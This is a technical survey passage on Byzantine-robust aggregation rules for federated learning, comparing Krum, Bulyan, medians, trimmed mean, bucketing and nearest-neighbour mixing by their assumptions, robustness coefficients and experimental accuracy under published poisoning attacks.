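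The first two tests used the largest number of Byzantine clients that Krum allows, nearly half. Averaging the subset with the smallest diameter withstood the attack in both, but under easier conditions, with six honest and five Byzantine clients and batches of 256 images. The other rules used batches of 83 on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10, so their gradients were noisier. In another CIFAR-10 run, with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the smallest-diameter rule failed too.

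The tests with 9 Byzantine clients show that Bulyan stops the attack it was designed to stop. They do not show that both stages are necessary, because the paper did not test the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. The paper also did not test Bulyan against an attack that spreads its error over all coordinates. It does include such an attack, aimed at rules that measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. On MNIST, this attack defeated the versions of Krum, the medoid and the smallest-diameter average that use this distance.

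### What Bulyan costs

El Mhamdi and colleagues measured how much Bulyan slows learning when there are no attackers. They ran it with 39 honest clients but set f to 9, then compared its accuracy with that of averaging at a fixed early round. They found that batches of 24 images per client on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 were enough to minimise the slowdown.

In this setting, Bulyan averages only three values per coordinate, but because they are the middle three of 21, the result is about as precise under Gaussian noise as an average of 14 gradients. Krum's output is roughly as noisy as a single gradient, and an average of all 39 would be more precise than either.

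Multi-Bulyan is designed to recover more of this precision. Each call to Multi-Krum returns both the lowest-scoring vector and an average of several low-scoring vectors. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the lowest-scoring vectors, then, in each coordinate, averages the values from the averaged vectors that lie nearest to that median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested it without attackers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 11 clients and f = 2. It nearly matched averaging, while the coordinate-wise median was clearly less accurate.

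Bulyan also adds to the server's computation. Its running time is O(n²d), the same order as Krum's, if the server computes all the distances once and reuses them. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that Bulyan does not scale because it runs Krum many times. Still, *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) reports a noticeable overhead in practice, measured against unmodified TensorFlow, of 19% for weak resilience with Multi-Krum and 43% for strong resilience with Bulyan.

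The limit on the number of Byzantine clients may be a bigger obstacle for many users. Guerraoui and colleagues used 15 clients and tested Bulyan with three attackers but not six, citing the amount of computation it needs. Six attackers would have required at least 27 clients anyway.

### Aggregating one layer at a time

A server can also limit how far an attacker can shift a single coordinate by applying the aggregation rule to each layer of a neural network separately. The network in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) had about 600 parameters in its first convolutional layer and 1.6 million in its first dense layer. With noise of 0.01 per coordinate, an attacker could shift one coordinate by about 0.24 in the small layer but still by about 12.6 in the large one,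 so the method helps least in the layers with the most parameters.

Krum's theoretical guarantee depends on the ratio of noise to gradient length. García-Márquez and colleagues argue that applying Krum layer by layer also improves this guarantee, because a layer has less noise than the whole vector. But a layer's gradient is shorter too, and in the worst layer the ratio is at least as high as in the whole vector.

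Without attackers, applying Krum to each layer separately raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.4% to 86.5%. However, the attack in the paper used randomly labelled training data, not an error in a single coordinate. The paper's results for "Bulyan" are also not evidence about the rule described here, because the paper's version averages the five vectors with the lowest Krum scores, which is Multi-Krum with m = 5.

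## What the guarantees assume about honest clients

Every guarantee so far assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine clients, but it also depends on assumptions about the honest ones. Depending on the rule, the proofs require well-behaved gradient noise, identically distributed data, a known f, enough honest clients in every round, and clients that send gradients rather than trained models. When one of these assumptions fails, a robust rule can do worse than a plain average, sometimes even without an attacker.

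### The shape of the noise

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples in which every client is honest and draws from the same distribution. In the simplest, an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, and the average gets closer to it as more clients join. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so their error stays at 1 however many clients there are. The paper makes the same claim about Bulyan, but when f is below about n/6, Bulyan averages enough values to include both signs. The median is equally likely to be +1 or −1, though, so its errors from different rounds tend to cancel.

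When honest clients' noise is skewed, the median and trimmed mean can have an error that adding more clients does not remove. For example, the density 3x⁻⁴ on x ≥ 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, but its median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. If a server estimates the mean by minimising the average of (θ − x)²/2, each client's gradient is θ − x. With many clients, the median gradient is zero at θ = 1.26, so training stops there instead of at 1.5. With a trimmed mean that discards a tenth of the gradients at each end, it stops at about 1.34. Neither result contradicts the bounds in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, because this density has infinite absolute skewness and its tails are too heavy to be sub-exponential. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that heavy-tailed noise is common in deep learning.

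The third example uses MNIST with unequal classes. Half the images belong to the first class, a quarter to the second, and so on. Karimireddy and colleagues shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 clients and used batches of one image. In a typical round, about twelve clients draw an image from the two most common classes and four draw one from the other eight. Krum and both kinds of median treat those four gradients as outliers. Models trained with these rules stopped improving at 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes in the test set, where the classes were unequal in the same way. On a balanced test set, a model that classified only those two classes correctly would score about 20%. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

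Their Theorem I generalizes such examples. It proves that there are simple convex problems with bounded noise variance on which ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many clients take part and even if all are honest. It does not show that such problems are typical. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, because averaging many examples makes the noise nearly Gaussian. If each client in the ±1 example averages nine draws, the median of many clients is ±1/9 instead of ±1. The researchers advise more caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks.

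### Clients with different data

Larger batches reduce the noise within each client but not the differences between clients. Let Qᵢ be the expected loss on client i's data, and Q the average of Qᵢ over the honest clients. The usual measure of heterogeneity is a number ζ² such that, at every θ,

average over honest clients of ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ ζ².

With i.i.d. data ζ is zero, and honest gradients differ only because of noise.

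Suppose ten honest clients train a keyboard model, and three of them write in a second language. One parameter matters only for that language. For that parameter, those three clients send 10 and the other seven send 0, with no noise, so ζ² is 21. The honest mean is 3, but the median and the trimmed mean with b = 3 are both 0 in every round, so the model never learns the second language. The server cannot distinguish these three clients from three colluding attackers, which is why heterogeneity makes some error unavoidable for every method.

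*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* measures this effect on MNIST. The table below shows test accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of results come from 20 honest clients and unbalanced classes. The last two come from 25 clients and balanced classes. Five of these 25 clients are Byzantine and carry out a "mimic" attack, in which they all copy the same honest client, so its data count six times. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original.

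| Rule | No attack, i.i.d. | No attack, different data | Mimic, i.i.d. | Mimic, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |

With i.i.d. data, the robust rules stay within three points of the average. When data differ between clients, the rules lose up to 55 points to an attack that barely affects the average. Bucketing and mixing, which average some of the clients' vectors before applying the rule, recover part of this loss.

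A robust rule can reduce the influence of large honest clients as well as small ones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied three medical collaborations: four hospitals predicting heart disease, six regions predicting breast cancer survival, and six centres classifying skin lesions. In one set of runs, every client was honest but the server guarded against one attacker. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median gave the least influence to clients whose updates lay farthest from the rest. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, which received between half and two thirds of an equal share of influence. For skin lesions, it was the largest centre, with 53% of the images. The median and geometric median gave it less than half an equal share, while the smallest centre, with 2% of the images, received more than one and a half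 times an equal share.

The effect on accuracy also varied. On the skin data, the geometric median raised accuracy at the smallest centre from 76.6% to 91.3%, but lowered overall balanced accuracy (the average over lesion classes) from 49.6% to 44.2%. Krum's overall balanced accuracy was 23.2%. On the heart data, the coordinate-wise median gave higher accuracy than plain averaging, both overall and at the hospital with the lowest accuracy.

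Weighting hospitals by their number of examples, as federated averaging does, gave the largest skin centre more than half the weight, so the weighted median returned that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% with the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the collaboration. Malkani recommends first trimming or selecting updates by client count, then weighting only those that remain.

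These experiments used linear models and at most six clients, so the effects may be larger or smaller in networks of phones. But Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that any rule that filters outliers may discard minority perspectives.

### When the server misjudges f

If a rule takes f as an input, a wrong value can harm the whole training run, not just a single aggregate. Chen and colleagues analyse this for a server that prepares for b Byzantine clients.

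If a rule is designed to tolerate fewer attackers than are present (b < f), the guarantee can fail completely. For some training problem and some rule robust to b attackers, the loss grows without bound from any starting point and at any constant learning rate. If b ≥ f, training remains stable, but the best possible bound on the final squared gradient is of order ζ² times b/(n − f − b), the ratio that also limits the accuracy of a single aggregate. Overestimating the number of attackers therefore raises this bound more when honest clients' data differ more.

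Their experiment fits this pattern. Sixteen clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the server used the trimmed mean. In the attacked runs, four clients sent random vectors. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| b | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
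| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers, f, by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 2 to 11. A server that is unsure of f should guess high. Guessing high reduces accuracy only slightly when clients hold similar data, but when their data were very different and there were no attackers, preparing for seven lowered accuracy by 22 points. Wang and colleagues report that their truncated-quadratic rule stays robust when the server has only an estimate of f.

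### Enough honest clients in every round

A federated server usually hears from only a small sample of clients in each round, and the limit on f applies to that sample. If a fraction δ of a large population is Byzantine, the probability that a random sample of k clients contains exactly i Byzantine ones is

C(k, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients from k. With δ = 10% and k = 10, at least five are Byzantine in about 0.16% of rounds. That is 1.6 expected rounds in a thousand, and the chance of at least one such round in a thousand is about 80%. Rules with stricter limits fare worse. Krum tolerates three Byzantine clients among ten, and 1.3% of rounds have more. Bulyan tolerates one, and 26% of rounds have more.

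These figures slightly overstate the risk for small populations, because each Byzantine client drawn leaves fewer to draw. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives the exact hypergeometric formula. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the exact formula lowers the chance of at least five in a sample of ten from 0.16% to 0.07%.

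According to Maric and Abbas, a round outside the limit does not necessarily ruin the model, since the outcome depends on the attack and on the honest updates. But a prepared attacker needs very few such rounds. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) notes that a Byzantine majority can destroy the whole training run in a single round, for example by sending enormous vectors.

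Larger samples reduce the risk quickly. With 20 clients instead of ten, at least half are Byzantine in only about seven rounds in a million. Allouah and colleagues prove that for T rounds and a desired probability p of never exceeding the limit, a sample of

⌈ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D⌉ + 2 clients, with D = −½·ln(4δ(1 − δ)),

is large enough if the server sets the rule's tolerance suitably. For 500 rounds and p = 99%, this gives 26 clients when 10% are Byzantine and 57 when 20% are. In their test with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed with samples smaller than 30, so the formula was cautious by a factor of about two.

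Small samples also force the server to overestimate f. With samples of 26 clients, Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine clients, although the average sample contained only 2.6. A larger sample reduces the error by letting the server assume a smaller Byzantine fraction, but beyond a second threshold, sampling more clients reduces the error by at most a constant factor. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, that threshold is a sample of about 200.

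All these calculations assume that Byzantine clients are no more likely to take part than honest ones. Suppose the Byzantine 10% of clients are always online, while honest clients are available a quarter of the time. By Maric and Abbas's formula, Byzantine clients then make up 31% of those available. In a random sample of ten, at least five are Byzantine in 16% of rounds, a hundred times as often as when all clients are equally available.

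Some methods can tolerate a Byzantine majority among the sampled clients. Malinovsky and colleagues have clients send changes in their gradients and limit the length of each change in proportion to the model's last step, which bounds the damage even if every sampled client is Byzantine. But the method needs either large batches or occasional full gradients, which Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, consider inefficient for deep learning. They instead have the server store a running average of each client's past gradients and apply the robust rule to all n stored vectors, so Byzantine clients remain a minority of the inputs whichever clients are sampled. In their tests, with 20% of clients Byzantine and 10% sampled per round, this method had the best accuracy. Its weakness is that many stored vectors are out of date.

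### Several local steps

Krum's theorem and others like it assume that each honest client sends an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. In federated averaging, the model update that a client sends after K local steps is generally a biased estimate of that gradient, even after rescaling.

Suppose two honest clients have losses (θ − 1)²/2 and 2(θ + 0.5)², and both start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After one local step they are at 0.1 and −0.2. The mean update is −0.05, which reduces their average loss. After 20 local steps they are at about 0.88 and −0.50, close to their separate minima. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 1.38, so an attacker can send an update further from the honest mean without standing out. The mean update is now +0.19, which increases the average loss, so even a rule that recovered the honest mean exactly would make the model worse.

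Smaller steps avoid this. With a learning rate of 0.005, 20 steps take the clients to 0.095 and −0.166, and the mean update of −0.035 again points the right way. Allouah and colleagues require a local learning rate of at most 1/(16LK), where L is the rate at which the gradient can change. The lasting error in their bound on the squared gradient is then of order

κ·(σ²/K + ζ²),

where κ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest mean, relative to the spread of the honest vectors. More local steps reduce the noise term because each update is roughly a sum of K gradients, whose independent errors partly cancel. They do not reduce the heterogeneity term. In experiments on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

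### Assumptions rule by rule

The table lists what the original proofs require. It includes Karimireddy and colleagues' centered clipping, which moves any vector farther than a set radius from a reference point back to that radius. The limits on f apply to the clients that report in a given round.

| Rule | Honest clients' data | Noise or sample size | What the server must know | Limit on Byzantine clients |
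|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | i.i.d. | η·σ smaller than the gradient's length | f | n > 2f + 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | i.i.d. | Bounded variance and absolute skewness | Nothing about f | n > 2f, with a margin that grows with d |
| Trimmed mean | i.i.d. | Sub-exponential | An upper limit on f | n > 2f |
| Geometric median of group means | i.i.d. | At least on the order of d·log(ns/k) examples in each of k groups | An upper limit on f, to choose k | k ≥ 2(1 + ε)f |
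| RFA | i.i.d., for least-squares problems | Bounded noise | Nothing about f | Less than half the total weight; corrupted clients must follow the aggregation steps |
| Bulyan | As for its base rule | As for its base rule, and similar in every coordinate | f | n ≥ 4f + 3 |
| Centered clipping | i.i.d. | Bounded variance | A clipping radius suited to the spread of honest vectors | f ≤ n/10, with the same clients Byzantine throughout |

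## Common definitions of robustness, and the rules compared under them

The original guarantees cannot be ranked because they bound different quantities under different assumptions. Krum's guarantee concerns the direction of the expected output, while the median's concerns the output's distance from the true gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the proofs also make different assumptions about noise, which makes the rules hard to compare. Some of these assumptions are so strict that they exclude even Gaussian noise. A rule may therefore have a better bound only because its proof uses a more convenient assumption.

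Later definitions assess the aggregation rule separately from the training run. They bound the distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors in terms of how much those vectors differ from one another. The bound does not depend on where the vectors came from, so it can be proved once and used in any analysis of training.

### Three ways to measure the error

Let S be a set of n − f of the received vectors x₁, …, xₙ, let x̄ be the mean of S, and let F be the rule's output. Each definition must hold for every such S, because any n − f clients could be the honest ones.

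*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* uses the expected squared distance between pairs of honest vectors. Suppose this is at most ρ² for every pair in S. A rule is a (δₘₐₓ, c)-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to δₘₐₓ,

E‖F − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ².

If there are no Byzantine clients, δ is zero and the rule must return the exact mean.

Farhadkhani and colleagues use the diameter of S, the largest distance between any two of its members. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if

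‖F − x̄‖ ≤ λ · max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the average squared distance from the mean, here called the spread. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S).

κ is the robustness coefficient. In the running example, the trimmed mean returns (1.8, 1.8) when the attacker sends (20, −20). If S contains the six honest vectors, the squared error is 0.13 and the spread is 1.58, a ratio of 0.08. The definition also covers the case where (20, −20) is honest and (0, 2) is Byzantine. The squared error is then 21.2 and the spread is 114, so κ must be at least their ratio, 0.19, for this rule when n = 7 and f = 1.

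(f, κ)-robustness implies the other two properties. The spread equals half the average squared distance between pairs, which cannot exceed half the squared diameter. An (f, κ)-robust rule is therefore a resilient averaging rule with λ = √(κ/2) and a robust aggregator with c = κ/(2δ). Allouah and colleagues note that c stays bounded as δ shrinks only if κ shrinks with it.

λ can also be converted back to κ, but the resulting bound, κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ², grows with the number of clients if λ stays the same. The squared diameter can be as much as 2(n − f) times the spread, because one unusual honest client can determine the diameter while barely affecting the spread.

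### Validity conditions

Researchers in distributed computing have traditionally used validity conditions instead. A validity condition requires the output to lie in a region defined using only the honest inputs.

Convex validity requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors. Suppose three clients send the corners of a triangle and one of them is Byzantine. The honest hull is one side of the triangle, but the server does not know which. The three sides have no point in common, so no output is guaranteed to be valid. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, convex validity is achievable only if f is below n/(d + 1). With 20 clients, it is therefore impossible to tolerate even one attacker once the model has 19 parameters.

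Box validity requires each coordinate of the output to lie within the range of the honest values. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean satisfy it when most clients are honest. However, the distance from a point in the box to the centre of the smallest ball containing the honest vectors can be √d times the ball's radius.

Cambus and colleagues propose using that ball itself. Requiring the output to lie inside it is still too strict in high dimensions, so they let the output lie up to c times the ball's radius from its centre. One rule achieves c < √2 whenever n > 2f, but it must compute a ball for every subset of n − f vectors. For n = 20 and f = 4, they prove upper bounds on c of 1.5 for averaging the subset with the smallest diameter, 2.67 for the geometric median and 4.33 for the medoid. The bound for the geometric median is very loose, because c = 1.03 is enough by the force argument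 given earlier.

An output that meets the relaxed condition is within c + 1 radii of the honest mean, so validity limits the error. But validity does not distinguish rules that reduce noise by averaging from those that don't. Even with no Byzantine clients, a rule can satisfy convex validity by returning any single client's vector, with all its noise.

### Where κ enters the training error

The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers gradient descent in which honest clients compute gradients on all their data, so there is no sampling noise. Let Q be the average loss of the honest clients, Q* its lowest value, ζ² the limit on heterogeneity and L the rate at which the gradient can change. The server uses a learning rate of 1/L and an (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds, then returns the parameters at which the aggregated gradient was shortest. At those parameters,

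‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L·(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

The proof starts from the definition of κ. The honest gradients have a spread of at most ζ², so the aggregate's squared error is at most κζ² in every round. For a step from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, this gives

‖∇Q(θₜ₋₁)‖² ≤ κζ² + 2L·(Q(θₜ₋₁) − Q(θₜ)).

The loss therefore falls whenever the squared gradient is larger than κζ². It cannot fall by more than Q(θ₀) − Q* in total, so the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most κζ² + 2L·(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T. The constants in the theorem are larger because the server does not have access to the true gradients and has to choose a round by its aggregate.

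More rounds shrink the second term but leave 4κζ² unchanged. If all honest clients have the same data, ζ is zero and any finite κ is enough to reach a stationary point. Otherwise, halving κ halves the lasting error in the bound. A version of the bound for noisy gradients and momentum (covered in the next section) also has a lasting error proportional to κζ².

### The coefficients

The table gives proven limits on κ. The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and both medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues. The trimmed mean discards b = f values at each end, and Multi-Krum averages m = n − f vectors.

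| Rule | Upper bound on κ | Upper bound, n = 20, f = 4 | Lower bound, n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n−f)/(n−2f)² | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Multi-Krum | (n−f)/(n−2f) · (√((n−2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² | 4.43 | 1.33 |
| Geometric median | 4·((n−f)/(n−2f))² | 7.11 | 1.29 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4·((n−f)/(n−2f))² | 7.11 | 1.29 |
| Krum | (√2+1)²·(n−f)/(n−2f) | 7.77 | 1.29 |

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 here. The section on lower bounds gives the proof.

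None of these bounds depends on the number of parameters, whereas Farhadkhani and colleagues' λ for the coordinate-wise rules contained a factor of up to √d or 2√(n − f), whichever was smaller. Squared distances avoid this factor because the squared error and the spread are both sums over coordinates, so a bound that holds in each coordinate also holds for the whole vector. Diameters do not add up in this way because the pair of clients farthest apart may differ from one coordinate to the next.

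Krum's bound has a short proof. The version of Krum analysed here counts n − f neighbours, including the vector itself. Let V be the spread of the honest vectors.

1. An average honest vector's squared distances to all the honest vectors add up to 2(n − f)V. The winning vector has the lowest score, so its score is at most this large.
2. At least n − 2f of the winner's neighbours are honest.
3. For each of these neighbours, the squared distance from the winner to the honest mean is at most twice the squared distance from the winner to the neighbour, plus twice that from the neighbour to the mean.
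4. Adding up these inequalities gives (n − 2f)·‖F − x̄‖² ≤ 4(n − f)V + 2(n − f)V.

This proves κ ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8 for n = 20 and f = 4. Allouah and colleagues published this bound in 2023. It holds whenever n > 2f, whereas an earlier analysis of Krum as a robust aggregator required n > 4f. Bareilles and colleagues weighted the two distances in step 3 differently, which replaces 6 with (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83, and lowers the bound to 7.77 for the same n and f.

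### The optimal coefficient

If a rule is (f, 8)-robust, it is also (f, 100)-robust, so κ alone does not identify how robust a rule is. Bareilles and colleagues define the optimal coefficient κ* as the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all possible inputs and all sets S, which is the smallest κ for which the definition holds. Any example gives a lower bound on κ*, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

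Suppose nine honest clients send 1, seven honest clients send 0, and four Byzantine clients also send 0. The honest mean is 0.56, but Krum returns 0 because most clients sent 0. The squared error is 1.29 times the spread, which gives a lower bound on Krum's worst-case error. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median also return 0, so the same bound applies to them.

Suppose twelve honest clients send 0, four honest clients send −1, and four Byzantine clients send a number just below 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are, so Multi-Krum gives them better scores. It averages them with the zeros and returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is 1.33 times the spread. The trimmed mean discards both groups of four and returns 0, which is half as far from the honest mean.

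The table may not show the true order, because the gaps between the bounds are wide. The trimmed mean's κ* could be as high as 2.67 and Krum's as low as 1.29. The comparison is clearer with fewer attackers. With two Byzantine clients among 20, the trimmed mean is provably more robust by this measure than Krum and both medians, because its upper bound is 0.84 and their lower bound is 1.

The difference grows as the Byzantine fraction falls, because the trimmed mean's κ approaches zero. Allouah and colleagues show that κ for Krum and both medians stays above 1/3 however many honest clients there are. When the honest clients are evenly split between two values, a single Byzantine client can decide which value these rules output. Allouah and colleagues call their analysis tight, but they justify this only up to constant factors. Bareilles and colleagues leave finding κ* for the trimmed mean and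 both medians as an open problem.

### What is new about Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Four years earlier, however, Farhadkhani and colleagues had proved that a modified Multi-Krum is resilient averaging, with

λ = (1 + √((n−f)/(n−2f))) · min(1, (n−m)/(n−f)).

The modification is to count one more neighbour in each score, as Bareilles and colleagues also do.

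For n = 20, f = 4 and m = 16, the 2022 formula gives λ = 0.54, which converts to κ ≤ 9.3. The 2026 paper bounds κ directly, and when m = n − f, its bound depends only on the Byzantine fraction. The direct bound is therefore 4.43 both in this example and with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, whereas the bound implied by the 2022 result rises from 9.3 to 46.

The older result gives a tighter bound when there are few Byzantine clients. For one Byzantine client among 20, it implies κ ≤ 0.43, while the 2026 formula gives κ ≤ 1.92. The 2026 bound approaches 1 as the Byzantine fraction goes to zero, even though Multi-Krum with m = n is plain averaging and has no error when every client is honest.

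In the newer analysis, Multi-Krum's upper bound is the same as Krum's for small m. If attackers are very rare, the bound starts to fall once m exceeds about 17% of the clients. With n = 20 and f = 4, it starts to fall at m = 10.

### Bucketing

A server can also make the vectors more alike before it applies a robust rule. Bucketing shuffles the vectors at random, divides them into groups of s, and passes the group averages to the rule. It resembles the median of means, except that the server draws new groups each round and can use any robust rule. On average, grouping honest vectors divides their spread by about s.

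The first drawback is that an individual round may not reduce the spread. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 1 and 1, and s = 2. With probability 2/3, each group contains one 0 and one 1, so both averages are 0.5 and the spread disappears. With probability 1/3, the groups are {0, 0} and {1, 1}, and the spread is unchanged. Allouah and colleagues warn that attackers can do the most damage in rounds like these.

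Bucketing also shares a weakness with the median of means, because each Byzantine client can corrupt the average of its whole group. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, random groups of two give ten averages. The four Byzantine clients are all in different groups 69% of the time, and then 40% of the rule's inputs are bad instead of 20%.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues' alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the robust rule to the n averages.

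In the running example, each average covers six of the seven vectors. The attacker's vector (20, −20) is the farthest from every honest one, so all six honest vectors become (1.5, 2), the honest mean. The attacker's vector becomes (4.83, −1.67). Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean then return (1.5, 2), whereas without mixing they were off by between 0.33 and 0.5. If the attacker's vector were closer to the honest ones, it would be included in some of their averages.

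Mixing works because an honest client's average differs from the honest mean in at most f of its n − f members. Any Byzantine vector that gets in must also be at least as close to that client's vector as the honest vector it displaced. Allouah and colleagues use this to prove that if a rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For a rule whose κ is bounded by a constant, this is of order f/n, which is the best possible. The guarantee holds in every round, while bucketing's holds only on average. The method takes O(n²d) time, the same order as Krum.

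The constant 8 limits the theorem's usefulness for realistic systems. Using the 2023 formula for Krum, mixing lowers the bound from 6.33 to 3.09 when one of 20 clients is Byzantine, but raises it from 8 to 18 when four are. Mixing can lower a rule's bound only if fewer than one client in nine is Byzantine. For the trimmed mean, whose κ already has the best possible order, mixing makes the bound worse even with one Byzantine client among 20.

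In experiments, mixing helped far more than these bounds suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. The mix of digits differed greatly between clients. They tried five attacks: ALIE, inner product manipulation, label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent under the attack that reduced it most, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

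| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures use the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may overstate the final models' accuracy. Mixing did not give the best results against every attack. Under ALIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Under sign flipping, it reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with mixing.

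The median and trimmed mean give identical results with bucketing here. Groups of two turn 17 vectors into nine, and the trimmed mean then discards the four highest and four lowest values, which leaves only the median.

The large gain for the trimmed mean is the hardest to explain, since its bound gets worse with mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis, instead of a worst-case one, might explain it. They also measured the aggregation error directly on CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine clients among 17. The error relative to the spread of the honest vectors was consistently lower with mixing than with bucketing under both attacks they tried.

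## Attacks spread over many rounds: centered clipping and momentum

The coefficient κ limits how far Byzantine clients can move the output in one round, but training takes many rounds, and small errors in the same direction add up. Suppose the aggregated gradient has noise with a standard deviation of 1 in some coordinate, and attackers shift that coordinate by 0.1 every round, which is too little for the server to notice in any single round. After 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 10 and the noise to about 10, because independent errors partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the shifts add up to 1,000 and the noise to about 100.

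### Two attacks that hide in the noise

In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, every Byzantine client sends the honest mean plus z standard deviations in each coordinate. The attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data. They choose z so that a few honest values are likely to lie further out. Together with the clients that sent those values, the attackers form a majority, which controls the median. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, they need two such honest values. The paper sets z to 1.75, which is too high, since on average only one of the 26 honest values lies beyond it. Karimireddy and colleagues use a corrected formula that gives about 1.43.

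The experiments used 51 clients and a network that reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers. In a first test with plain averaging, shifting every client's parameters by half a standard deviation per round cut accuracy to 28.4%, and shifting them by a full standard deviation cut it to 20.9%. In the main test, 20% of clients were Byzantine and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation.

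| Rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |

The drops must be relative to the original accuracy, because a drop of 66 percentage points would exceed it. Krum's implied accuracy is about the same as when every client was shifted, which suggests that it selected an attacker's vector in nearly every round. Averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging is still no defence, because one attacker could send an enormous vector instead.

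Even smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain pattern. With 12 attackers limited to shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, MNIST models trained with Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean misclassified at least 99.9% of images that carried the pattern. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

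*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) presents inner product manipulation, an attack on the direction of the step in which every Byzantine client sends −ε times the honest mean. As training approaches a stationary point, the gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so an output close to the honest mean can still point the opposite way.

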